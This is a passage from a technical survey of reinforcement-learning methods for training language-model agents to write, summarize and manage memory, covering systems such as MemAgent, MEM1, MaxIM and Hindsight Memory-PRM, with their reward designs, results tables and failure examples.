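| **What is scored** | The answer to a later question | Answers, working function calls, compactness and the form of entries | The answer, use of the context window, and the contents and use of the store |
| **When** | After an edit, once the reader has answered | Answers and compactness after the last chunk; calls and entries at each step | At the end of the third stage |
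| **By whom** | Software that checks for an exact match | Mostly software; Qwen3-32B judges the entries | A language model judges the answer, stored entries and retrieved entries; software checks the rest |
| **Penalties** | None | No separate penalty, but a longer memory earns less | For giving no answer, taking too many turns or exceeding the token budget |

Memory-R1's reward does not directly favor a small store. If the manager loses a fact, the cause may be an ordinary mistake or a lack of questions that required the fact. In Mem-α and AgeMem, leaving out a fact can also raise the reward, through the compactness term or the rating of stored entries.

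### What the designers fixed

Training affects only some of the decisions that determine what information the answering model receives. Memory-R1 trains its manager to choose an operation and word the entry. It fixes the format of the store, the similarity search and the number of entries retrieved, and it leaves the extraction step untrained. If that step misses a remark about a second dog, the manager cannot store it.

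Mem-α trains a model to choose what to extract and which memory component to put it in. The three components, the 512-token limit on core memory and the BM25 search are fixed. Because BM25 matches words, it may fail to find an entry about a "puppy" when the question asks about a "dog". The model would then lose reward for a fact it had stored correctly, and training could push it toward wording that BM25 is more likely to match.

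AgeMem has the most freedom, since it also learns when to search and what to search for. But its designers set the similarity measure, the filtering cutoff and the 8,192-token context limit, and wrote the instructions for producing summaries.

A developer can also train the timing of memory operations without changing the language model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues do this in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) with MemCon, a small program that runs on top of an existing memory system. MemCon keeps a table of how well each operation has worked in different situations and uses the table to choose when to retrieve, consolidate, forget or do nothing. The reward is 1 for a completed task and −0.5 for a failure, plus a bonus for finishing quickly.

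With GPT-4.1-mini, MemCon raised the success rate on 134 simulated household tasks from 59.7% to 67.9%, although some of the gain came from reusing earlier plans and breaking tasks into parts. MemCon does not write the entries itself, and the underlying memory system determines how consolidating and forgetting work. Each decision gets credit only for its effect on the current task, so a cleanup gets no credit for helping with a later one.

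## Training an agent to rewrite a running summary

In several systems, the agent's whole memory is a running summary. Like Mem-α's core memory, it changes only when the model rewrites all of it, so a fact stays in memory only if the model copies it into every new version.

### MemAgent

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to documents too long for the context window. The agent works in a window of about 8,000 tokens, with 1,024 for the question, 1,024 for the memory, 5,000 for a chunk of the document and 1,024 for the output.

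1. The model reads the question, the current memory and the next chunk.
2. It writes a new memory, which replaces the old one.
3. The software discards the chunk and repeats the process with the next one.
4. After the last chunk, the model answers using only the question and the memory.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the document, because the context window stays the same size. The agent is also given the question at the start, which makes deciding what to keep much easier than it is for an everyday assistant.

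Every step is a separate conversation with the model, and only the last one produces an answer to score. MemAgent's training method, a variant of GRPO, applies the result to all of them:

$$\hat{A}_{i,j,t} = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

Here *i* is the attempt, *j* the conversation and *t* the token. The reward *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A document of 28,000 tokens takes seven conversations, six to update the memory and one to answer. If 12 of the 16 attempts in a group succeed, every token in all the conversations of a successful attempt gets +0.25, and every token in a failed attempt gets −0.75.

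In one of the researchers' examples, the question was where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk mentioned Ghost, a Swedish production team in New York, and the agent noted it in case it mattered. Two chunks later the agent found the director, Adriana Trigiani of Greenwich Village, and answered correctly, but it kept the note about Ghost. In training, a success like this would make such notes more likely.

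### Tests beyond the training length

Yu, Chen and colleagues trained MemAgent on documents of up to 60,000 tokens, which take about a dozen rewrites of the summary. Most of the questions came from HotpotQA. The researchers removed about half of all the questions because a model could answer them without the document, so the agent would have been rewarded no matter what it kept in its summary.

They then tested it on documents of up to 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 rewrites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for systems built on 14-billion-parameter models. In the retrieval system, a similarity search picked eight articles for the model to read.

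| Document length | Rewrites | MemAgent | Retrieval | Long-context model reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.2 |
| 112,000 | 23 | 81.3 | 76.6 | 50.0 |
| 448,000 | 90 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 8.6 |
| 896,000 | 180 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| 3,500,000 | 700 | 71.1 | 64.8 | not tested |

MemAgent lost only about nine points over a 500-fold increase in length. The long-context model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, is old, so its collapse is weak evidence about current models. Retrieval is the more demanding comparison. Each test had 128 questions, so MemAgent's lead of 1.6 points at 896,000 tokens amounts to two questions. At 3.5 million tokens it led by eight.

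Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure lost much more accuracy as documents got longer, so the model had to learn to use it. A larger memory did not clearly help. On a set of shorter documents, the 14B model averaged 51.0 with a 1,024-token memory and 48.5 with a 4,096-token memory, though the larger memory left room for only 1,928 tokens of text at a time.

### How MemAgent loses facts

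Yu, Chen and colleagues also describe some failures. In one, the agent had to find the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. Early on, the agent filled its memory with the headquarters of unrelated companies, including several pizza chains. At step 289 it read that Tata Consultancy Services is headquartered in Mumbai. At the next step it added this fact to the end of the list, where the length limit cut it off mid-sentence.

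The memory also contained a line about an unnamed company with headquarters in Faridabad. The agent had already lost a true fact, and at step 317 it filled the gap by wrongly attaching this line to Tata. At step 433 it learned that Warrier had worked for Tata and concluded that the answer was Faridabad.

For another question, the agent had to name the younger brother of a guest star in "The Hard Easy", an episode of a cartoon series. The agent first read that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray, and judged this irrelevant. Seventy-two steps later it read that Doyle-Murray was a guest star, but by then it had no record of his brother. It could have answered by rereading the document, which MemAgent does not do.

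The agent gained no reward by leaving these facts out, because its reward depended only on the answer. In the first case, the agent wasted much of its space and then ran out. In the second, it could not yet know that the fact mattered. Better training might still have taught it to save family relationships when the question asks about a brother, and it had in fact saved the name of a racing driver's younger brother.

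### MEM1

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that searches for information. At each turn, the model writes an internal state, a text that records what it has learned and reasons about what to do next. It then issues a search query or gives its answer. After a search, the model reads the old state, the query and the results, then writes a new state and either another query or its answer. The software then deletes the old state, query and results, keeping only the instructions, the original task and what the model has just written.

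When given two questions, the trained agent kept separate notes on each. When it made no progress on one, it noted the difficulty and switched to the other. Reasoning and memory share the same text, so a conclusion can replace the search results that led to it. If the conclusion is wrong, the agent no longer has the evidence against it, though it can search again.

The changing context complicates training. Zhou and colleagues join all the turns into one long sequence and apply a mask that hides from each token any text that was not in the context when the model wrote that token. Without the mask, training would evaluate the agent's later choices as if the agent could still see the deleted results.

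The agent earns a reward for exactly matching the reference answers, with no bonus for keeping its state short. Training tasks combined two questions, and test tasks combined up to 16. The table gives the average number of correct answers per task and the largest number of tokens in the context.

| Questions per task | MEM1 (7B), correct | Qwen2.5-14B, correct | MEM1, peak tokens | Qwen2.5-14B, peak tokens |
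|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 640 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 801 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 1,040 | 3,840 |

MEM1 did better than a model twice its size on the longer tasks and used far less context. But it answered only 12% of the questions in the 16-question tasks, so it got hardly more right per task than in the 8-question tasks. An untrained 7B model with the same prompt and deletion rule averaged 0.40 correct answers out of 16. Training therefore helped, but it taught the agent to search as well as to remember, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

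### SUPO and training on summaries

MEM1 rewrites its state after every search. An agent that edits code may instead take dozens of actions before its window fills up. SUPO, a method by Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, trains such an agent to summarize its history periodically and continue from the summary. The episode becomes a chain of segments. In simplified form, the gradient that training follows is

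$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} A\,\nabla \log \pi(y_{k,t} \mid c_{k,t})\right]$$

where *y* is a token the model wrote in segment *k*, *c* is the context it could see at that moment, and *A* is the advantage of the whole episode. The tokens include both the tool calls and the summaries. If the episode succeeds, training makes the wording of its summaries more likely, just as it does with the commands. Lu and colleagues also found that on complex search tasks, the trained agent improved further when they allowed more rounds of summarizing than it had had in training.

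According to *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), *ReSum* (2025) also cuts an episode at each summary and shares the final reward among the segments, but it does not train the summarizer.

Li, Hou and colleagues tested how much the summaries matter by changing only the model that summarized for the agent. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ranged from 49.0% with the worst summarizer to 55.5% with the best. Their method, CompactionRL, trains both summarizing and coding with the same final reward. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used this method in training.

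### Composer

Cursor, a developer of AI coding tools, trains its Composer models in much the same way, as Cassano and Rush describe in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When the context reaches a fixed length, the software prompts the model for a summary. The model reasons about what to include, writes the summary and continues from it. The software also carries over the state of the plan and the remaining tasks. The final reward applies to every token the model produced, including those in the summaries.

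Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned prompt thousands of tokens long, which listed what a summary should contain. The prompted summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than a request to summarize the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's internal benchmark, Composer's summaries halved the error caused by compaction.

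In one test, an early version of Composer had to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated processor. It solved the problem in 170 turns, at one point condensing more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000. The summary listed the files, the fixes so far and the reasons for them. It also recorded that the game had not yet produced an image and included suggestions for where to look for the fault.

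The shorter summaries may not result directly from a reward for brevity. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, but does not list summaries among the penalized items. An agent that forgets something and has to repeat work would also receive a larger penalty, because it would take more turns.

A summary can preserve a fact and still lead the agent to make a mistake. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a coding agent trained by imitation that recorded an unresolved syntax error in its summary but proposed finishing the task anyway. It submitted code that failed because of a syntax error. On the same task, a version trained with reinforcement learning proposed checking the work first and succeeded. This is a single example, but it shows why counting the facts in a summary is not enough to judge its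 quality.

### Context folding

A summary triggered by a full context window can interrupt the agent in the middle of a subtask. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, let the agent choose its own subtasks and condense the context after each one. The agent calls a *branch* tool to start a subtask, such as finding a function in a large codebase, and a *return* tool to end it with a message about the result. The software then removes the steps in between from the context and keeps the message. In one example, condensing four branches this way reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

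Rewarding only the final answer did not teach the agent to fold well. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions, this training increased the average length of the main thread from 12,195 to 22,285 tokens, and the agent finished fewer tasks within its limits. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties to individual tokens:

- −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half the window, except in turns that create a branch
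- −0.2 for tokens in a branch that strays from its subtask, as judged by another language model
- −1 for tokens in a failed tool call

The training method adds the penalty to the final reward, which is 0 or 1, and keeps the sum between 0 and 1. The penalties therefore have no effect in a failed attempt, where the score is already 0. In a successful attempt, a penalty of −1 lowers a token's score to 0, as if the attempt had failed. With these penalties, the main thread shrank to 7,752 tokens.

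| System after training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summary when the window is full | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, final reward only | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding with penalties | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

All four systems used the same 36-billion-parameter model. Folding clearly helped on the research questions but made little difference on the coding tasks. The penalties favor a short main thread, and a *return* message takes up space there, so the penalties may also give the agent a reason to leave details out of the message.

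### ContextPilot

*ContextPilot* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a wider choice of tools. The agent can take notes, delete or summarize single messages, or fold its entire history into a short summary and keywords. Unlike the folded branches above, the old messages remain in an index that the agent can search.

Pan and colleagues also point out that a correct answer doesn't prove the agent managed its context well. In one run, an agent found the right name by searching repeatedly, without saving any notes. In another, it kept notes and cleared old text, but named the wrong guitarist. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce the first agent's behavior and discourage the second's.

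Their training method restarts the task from selected context decisions and tries several continuations. It restarts more often from decisions that greatly changed the length of the context or made the model less certain about what to write next. The value of a state is the average reward of all complete attempts that passed through it. If three of four continuations after a deletion succeed and rewards are 0 or 1, the state after the deletion has a value of 0.75, even if the original attempt failed. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four tests from 65.8 to 69.4.

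### Overwriting compared with an editable store

Both designs can lose a fact permanently. Memory-R1's untrained manager did so when it deleted the entries about Buddy. But an entry in a store stays there until the model changes it, while a running summary loses a fact as soon as the model fails to copy it. The agent can then recover the fact only if its source is still available. MEM1 can repeat a search and a coding agent can reopen a file, but neither method recovers an instruction that a user gave only in conversation.

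Developers can avoid the problem by saving the original text. *ACM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) stores the old messages on disk and labels each summary so that the agent can look up the messages behind it. Before any special training, this agent correctly answered 63.5% of 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, compared with 60.8% for ReSum with the same model. This is weak evidence that recovering old messages helps on its own, because the gap is only four questions and the agent also chose when to summarize. *ECHO* (2026) avoids a collapsed summary by rebuilding the context from records of selected earlier turns.

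Errors also accumulate differently in a running summary than in a store. If a model copies a fact correctly 99.9% of the time, the fact has about a 50% chance of surviving 700 rewrites. MemAgent's small decline suggests that it copies far more reliably than that. The model also sees any mistake in its summary at every later step, as with the false headquarters in Faridabad. A wrong entry in a store affects an answer only when the retriever returns it, but such entries can accumulate unnoticed, and the retriever can miss correct ones.

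Training reaches more of the memory process when the memory is a running summary. In MemAgent, MEM1 and SUPO, the same model writes and uses the memory, with no separate retriever in between. Memory-R1 trains neither its extraction step nor its retriever, although its reward is more informative about each edit because it scores one turn's edits at a time. On the longest training documents, a single MemAgent reward covers about a dozen rewrites and cannot show which one lost a fact. The designers, rather than training, set MemAgent's chunk size and memory limit and the length at which Composer must summarize.

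## What a limited memory should preserve

A limited memory has to leave something out. Ideally, it leaves out only information that makes no difference to later decisions, in which case the memory is called sufficient.

### Sufficiency

A memory is sufficient if an agent that reads only the memory can decide as well as one that reads the full history. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), on agents that cannot observe everything relevant, sets two conditions. Let *H* be the history, *z* the memory, *a* the action and *r* the reward. The memory must predict the reward of each action as well as the history does:

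$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid H_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t, a_t]$$

It must also predict its own next state as well as the history does:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Without this requirement, a memory could omit Andrew's dog today and contain it tomorrow, when a question about the dog arrives. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) explains that if both conditions hold at every step, the agent can plan from the memory as if it saw everything relevant.

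A memory can describe the past poorly and still be sufficient for answering a question. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proves that, for a given question, two histories can share a memory with a loss of at most ε exactly when a single answer is within ε of the best answer for each. For example, the memory "two dogs" is enough to answer how many dogs Andrew has, whether they are named Buddy and Scout or Rex and Max, but not to answer what their names are.

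### Three goals for training

Whether a memory is sufficient depends on future decisions, so developers train memory toward something they can measure. This can be how well a model can reconstruct the past from the memory, how well the memory predicts what will matter, or whether it leads to success at a task.

These goals can require keeping different facts. Suppose Andrew tells an assistant a long story about a drive through the mountains, mentions that he plans to move to Denver, and says that his dog, Buddy, is allergic to chicken. The memory has room for one more line. Most of Andrew's later messages will be about the move, and each of those will name the city. He will also ask the assistant once to order dog food, and the reward depends only on that order.

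| Goal | Line to keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the conversation | The drive | It takes up most of the text |
| Predict Andrew's later messages | The move to Denver | Most of them concern it |
| Earn the reward | Buddy's allergy | Without it, the assistant may order the wrong food |

Which facts prediction selects depends on what the developers choose to predict. If they chose to predict the right dog food instead of Andrew's messages, prediction would also select the allergy.

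### MaxIM's bound on lost value

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, train a running summary to predict a chosen target. When the model reads a scientific paper, the target is the answers to later questions. In a conversation, it is the user's current state, including goals, preferences and mood. They derive a bound on how much an agent loses by reading the summary instead of the history:

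$$\mathbb{E}\big[|V^*(H_t) - V^*(z_t)|\big] \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sup_k I(Y_k; H_k \mid z_k)}$$

- *V*\*(*H*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect with the full history, and *V*\*(*z*) is the highest it can expect with the summary.
- *R*max is the largest possible size of the reward at one step.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less.
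- *I*(*Y*; *H* | *z*) is the information about the target *Y* that the history contains and the summary omits. The bound uses its largest value over all steps, written "sup".

If the summary omits nothing about the target, the right side is zero and the agent loses nothing.

The bound assumes that the history affects rewards and future events only through the target and the agent's actions, that the summarizer cannot see the target, and that the agent acts only on the summary and the latest observation. The first assumption is the most demanding, because it fails if the developers choose a target that leaves out something important, such as Buddy's allergy.

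The bound is also very loose. With γ at 0.9, as in the experiments, and rewards between −1 and 1, the total reward lies between −10 and 10, so no summary could lower it by more than 20. The bound falls below 20 only if the summary omits less than about 0.03 bits at every step, while a yes-or-no fact with even odds carries one bit. The theorem gives a reason to reduce the omitted information, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much reward a realistic summary would lose.

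### Why lost information does not come back

At each step the summarizer reads only the old summary, the last action and the new observation. Call this input *x*. Jeong and colleagues show that the omitted information has two parts:

$$I(Y_t; H_t \mid z_t) = I(Y_t; x_t \mid z_t) + I(Y_t; H_{t-1} \mid x_t)$$

The term with *x* and *z* measures what the latest rewrite drops. The last term measures what was already missing from the input, and no rewrite can reduce it. If an earlier summary left out Buddy's allergy, the model can only guess at the allergy unless Andrew mentions it again, which puts it back into the input.

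If each rewrite loses at most ε, the total loss after *t* rewrites is at most *t*ε. But choosing the best summary at each step separately can work badly, because details from the first chunk may fill the space that later chunks need. In one experiment, a model trained to imitate the best of eight candidate summaries at each step scored 29.1 on a test with scientific papers, down from 31.3 before this training.

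### Rewarding prediction leaves room for invention

Jeong and colleagues also argue, in a lemma, that a reward for prediction alone allows the model to make things up. Suppose the summary records Buddy's allergy and adds that a vet diagnosed it in May, which Andrew never said. The summary still points to the right dog food, so it earns the same reward as one without the invented diagnosis. More generally, a summary can surround facts from the history with an invented story without changing how well it predicts the target. The reward therefore doesn't discourage such stories, and language models readily produce plausible ones.

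A detail invented in the summary may point to the right answer by luck, but not reliably, because a summary cannot contain more information about the target than the history does.

To discourage invention, MaxIM adds a consistency reward that ties each summary to its input. A second model, the critic, compares how probable the summary's words are with and without that input:

$$r_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{|z_t|}\sum_i \log\frac{q(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t,<i},\, x_t)}{q(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t,<i})}$$

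Here *q* is the critic's probability for each token *i*, given the tokens before it. A claim with no support in the input is no more probable with the input than without it, so it adds nothing to the score or lowers it. But the input includes the old summary, so once one rewrite has included an invented claim, copying that claim in the next rewrite counts as consistent.

The critic scores prediction similarly, by how much more probable the summary makes the target. In the experiments with papers, training added both scores to the task reward, then phased them out between steps 450 and 600 of 1,000, leaving only the task reward.

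### MaxIM's experiments

In one test, a summarizer built on Gemini 2.5 Flash read a paper in up to 25 chunks and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens. Another model then used the final summary to answer five multiple-choice questions that the summarizer had not seen. It earned one point for a right answer, lost a third of a point for a wrong one, and scored zero for saying that the summary lacked the information.

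In the other test, the summarizer tracked the state of a simulated user. An assistant read the summary, the previous exchange and the newest message, and GPT-4.1 rated the user's satisfaction out of 10. The table compares this rating with the rating for an assistant that had no summary. The last column gives the share of claims in the final conversation summaries that contradicted or distorted the conversation.

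| Rewards used in training | Score on papers | Change in satisfaction | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | −0.09 | 11.0% |
| Task | 54.4 | −0.30 | 7.0% |
| Task and prediction | 51.5 | −0.18 | 6.5% |
| Prediction and consistency | 50.3 | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| All three (MaxIM) | 66.4 | +0.05 | 4.3% |

On the papers, the full combination clearly did best. Its lead over the task reward alone was larger, 48.6 to 32.2, in a separate test on details from early in the paper, which had to survive at least 13 more rewrites of the summary. Extra space helped almost as much as training. The untrained model scored 64.3 when its summary could be 2,000 tokens long.

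The conversations show a weakness in the task reward, which scored only the final summary. A summarizer trained on that reward alone scored 8.8 out of 10 on it, close to MaxIM's 9.0, but the assistant did worse with its summaries than with none. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to errors in earlier summaries, which misled the assistant during the conversation. MaxIM's gain of 0.05 over no summary is too small to mean much, but its lead of 0.35 over the summarizer trained on the task reward alone is statistically solid.

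The evidence for the lemma is mixed. Without the consistency reward, false claims rose from 4.3% to 6.5% in the conversations but fell from 1.1% to 0.6% on the papers. No experiment tested the case the lemma describes, in which prediction is the only reward. On the papers, the consistency reward raised the score by 15 points even though false claims were already rare, so most of its benefit there must have come from something other than preventing them.

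### SumOne and reconstructing the past

To train MaxIM, developers must decide what the summary is for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, need only records of agents at work. Their summarizer, a small model with 2 billion parameters, condenses the older part of an agent's history. The software then divides that history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides a random half of them. A larger model, whose weights stay fixed, tries to restore the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible text, and a judge model compares its attempt with the original. The reward is

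$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where Ω is the set of hidden blocks, *r* is the share of a block's content that the model recovered, and *p* is the share of its attempt that was correct. The last term penalizes the summary's length |*S*| relative to the limit *L*max. At the setting that worked best, λ = 0.1, text that fills another tenth of the limit has to raise average recovery by one percentage point to pay for itself. The reward can therefore favor leaving out a fact that the agent will need, if the fact makes up little of the history.

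Hiding blocks at random also gives the summary little credit for including repeated instructions. If a user repeats an instruction in four blocks, at least one of them stays visible about 94% of the time. When an agent uses the summarizer in practice, all four blocks disappear, so the instruction survives only if the summary includes it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the summaries on the research questions in DeepSearchQA, the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the smaller version of LongMemEval. CoMem is a rival summarizer trained on the behavior of the agent that uses its summaries.

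| What the model read | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per coding task | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | $0.286 | 0.77 |
| Agent's own summaries | 0.44 | 0.56 | $0.082 | not tested |
| Summaries by the untrained small model | 0.29 | 0.51 | $0.073 | 0.43 |
| CoMem | 0.32 | 0.57 | $0.065 | 0.31 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | 0.59 | $0.071 | 0.47 |

On the search and coding tasks, SumOne scored within four points of using the full history, at about a quarter of the cost. On LongMemEval, it lost 30 points. It had been trained only on search and coding, where an agent can often look up again what its summary left out.

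Reconstruction also gives an outdated fact as much credit as the current one. On LongMemEval's questions about facts that had changed, SumOne scored 0.43. A version trained on a judge's opinion of each summary as a whole scored 0.71 on those questions, though it did worse than SumOne overall.

### Deciding before the question is known

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Heuristics*, propose to treat each change to memory as a decision under uncertainty. The system would choose its actions to maximize

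$$\mathbb{E}\big[C_0 + \gamma C_1 + \gamma^2 C_2 + \cdots\big], \qquad \text{where } C_t = C(S_t, A_t, W_{t+1})$$

The state *S* includes the current message, a summary of the past and data such as how often the agent has used each entry. The action *A* specifies what to read, add and delete. *W* is information that arrives only after the agent acts, such as a new request. *C* is the resulting benefit minus penalties for things such as a growing store.

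The system would estimate the long-term value of every proposed addition or deletion, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. A final policy would weigh the proposals and could block a deletion if the uncertainty were too high. For example, if two entries both looked worthless but the system were sure about only one, it would delete only that one.

Sun, Chen and colleagues offer no algorithm or experiments. Learning the value of a deletion runs into the credit assignment problem, although some training methods estimate that value by removing an entry and checking whether the result changes. If the system overestimates the risk of deleting, the veto lets useless entries pile up. A veto also can't work when a running summary is full, because adding a new fact means cutting something else.

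The underlying difficulty is that the system must write its memory before it receives the question. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, estimate that this requires about as much extra memory as recording the question would, but it can require far more. Suppose a history contains 1,024 unrelated yes-or-no facts, and someone will ask about one of them at random. A memory written after the question needs one bit, for the answer. A memory written beforehand needs all 1,024 bits to guarantee a correct answer, whereas their estimate implies that 11 would be enough, one for the answer and 10 to record which fact the question concerns. If the memory stored only half of the facts and the reader guessed the rest, 75% of the answers would be correct.

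An agent can use a limited memory better if it knows which questions are likely. If 90% of questions concerned the same 100 facts, an agent that stored only those facts and again guessed on the rest would answer 95% correctly. A model can learn this kind of regularity in training. MaxIM's summarizer did not see the test questions, but it had trained on similar questions about papers from the same fields, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would serve users whose needs change.

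The alternative is to keep the original text and decide later what to use. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that, for the same budget, a memory that can recover dropped material does at least as well as one that can't, since they differ only on questions about that material. DeMem, the system in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description*, selects text for the model to read after the question arrives. With GPT-4o-mini, it answered 91% of LoCoMo's questions correctly, compared with 68% when the model read the full conversation. DeMem limits what the model reads but not what the system stores, so it avoids, rather than solves, the problem of choosing what to keep before the questions are known.

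## Crediting storage decisions whose value appears later

An outcome reward gives every storage decision in an episode the same credit, though an entry may not matter until months after the manager writes it. A skipped fact is even harder to trace than a bad entry. A log can show which entry misled the reader, but a skipped fact leaves no entry linking the wrong answer to the message that contained the fact.

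In *Uni-Mem* (2026), training a manager with standard GRPO raised accuracy by only 0.37 points, and assigning credit to particular events brought further gains. *AtomMem* (2026), which spreads credit evenly over all actions, states that a clear method for valuing each entry "remains elusive".

### How a shared score weakens the signal

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, estimate how much a shared score weakens the signal for each decision. They assume that the final score *R* is a sum of contributions from *K* decisions:

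$$R = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i$$

The contribution *c*ᵢ varies from episode to episode, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training scales the update for every decision by *R* − *b*, where *b* is a baseline such as the average score. If the contributions are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of *R* is σ√*K*. The ratio of signal to noise for one decision is then

$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma\sqrt{K}}$$

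In the experiments, the manager made about 37 decisions per episode, so the signal-to-noise ratio was roughly a sixth (1/√37) of what it would be if each decision had its own score. Averaging over *N* episodes reduces the noise by a factor of √*N*, so training would need about 37 times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

This is a rough estimate, because the effects of memory decisions don't simply add up. A second copy of a fact contributes little if the first is still stored, and a merge needs an earlier entry to merge with. Correlations between contributions can also increase the noise. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the noise would be 13 times that of a single decision instead of 6 times.

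Tied exam scores also waste training, because GRPO learns from score differences between attempts in the same group. In nearly half of the groups that Jia and colleagues sampled, every attempt got the same score.

### The ideal credit for an entry

Ideally, an entry's credit would be the result with the entry minus the result without it:

$$D_i = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{-e_i})$$

Here τ is the episode and τ with the superscript −*e*ᵢ is the same episode without entry *i*. Suppose the reader takes a 20-question exam and gets 15 right. Without the entry about Andrew's two dogs, it gets 14 right, so the entry's credit is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05. Luck on the other 19 questions affects both scores equally and cancels out.

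Measuring the exact effect of removing an entry takes a lot of computation. The manager may have read the entry while making later edits, so the rest of the episode has to be rerun without it, once for every entry.

### How Hindsight Memory-PRM assigns credit

Jia and colleagues approximate the ideal credit with a cheaper test. (PRM stands for process reward model, a model that scores the steps of a task as well as its result.) Their memory store has a layer for events and a layer for lasting facts about people, which the manager controls. A third layer automatically saves every message word for word. Training works as follows:

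1. The manager processes one session of conversation, about 22 turns long, eight times from the same starting memory. At most turns it makes one decision for each of its two layers: write a new entry, merge the information into an existing entry as a new version, or do nothing.
2. The reader takes the same exam with each of the eight memories. For each question it receives about ten retrieved entries, answers, and lists the entries it used. The software logs the retrievals and these citations.
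3. For suitable questions, the software deletes the cited entry that holds the answer, searches again, and has the reader answer a second time.
4. The software converts the logs into credit for individual decisions, and GRPO compares the eight attempts.

The deletion test needs special questions, because real conversations repeat themselves. When Jia and colleagues removed the source turn of a real LoCoMo question, the reader still answered 94.8% of these questions correctly. They estimate that detecting such a small effect would take about 340 repetitions. They therefore have a language model write questions that depend on a single turn, and they keep a question only if the reader

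- fails without any of the conversation,
- succeeds with only the source turn, and
- fails with everything except the source turn.

Between 51% and 59% of the questions pass. In a later check, removing the source turn made the reader fail 98.7% of the time, so one repetition is usually enough.

Each entry then receives credit according to what happened in the exam:

| Use of the entry | Credit |
|---|---|
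| No part in a correct answer | 0 |
| Retrieved for a correct answer but not cited | 0.3 |
| Cited for a correct answer, but not shown to be necessary | 0.6 |
| Cited for a correct answer that became wrong after deletion | 1.0 |
| Cited for a wrong answer that became correct after deletion | −1.0 |

If the reader answers that Andrew has two dogs, but answers "one" after the software deletes the memory entry about them, that entry earns a credit of 1.0. An entry that supports several answers gets its highest positive credit, not the sum. Every write or merge that contributed to an entry receives that entry's credit.

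Skipping a fact carries a separate penalty. Each question is labeled with its source turn. If the reader gets the question wrong and the manager stored nothing at that turn, the decision to do nothing loses reward.

These tests still leave most decisions unscored. About 26% of the decisions in an episode get credit from the table, and deletion tests check about 15%. Roughly 30 of the 37 decisions are to do nothing. To fill this gap, a second trained model, the critic, estimates a decision's value from the information available to the manager at the time. Jia and colleagues trained the critic on a larger model's edits, using later retrievals, citations and deletion tests as labels. To teach it about omissions, they took examples of writes that had proved necessary and made copies in which the manager did nothing instead.

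The reward for decision *t* is

$$r_t = 5R\,\mathbf{1}[t=T] + 3u_t - 1.5m_t + \lambda s_t$$

The exam score *R* counts only at the last decision, *T*. The other terms are the credit from the table (*u*), the penalty for a miss (*m*), and the critic's score (*s*). The weight λ falls from 1.2 to 0.2 during training.

### How much each signal helped

Jia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter manager on four LoCoMo conversations and tested it on 975 questions about five others. The versions below used the same store and reader.

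| Training of the manager | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6% |
| Imitation of a larger model's edits | 62.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward only | 63.4% |
| Imitation, then credit for observed use | 70.2% |
| Imitation, then credit that includes deletion tests | 77.5% |

Adding the outcome reward to imitation raised the score by less than a point, as the estimate above would suggest. The version with observed use gained 6.8 points more, but that gain can't be attributed to retrievals and citations alone, because this version also included the penalty for misses and the critic, which had learned partly from deletion tests.

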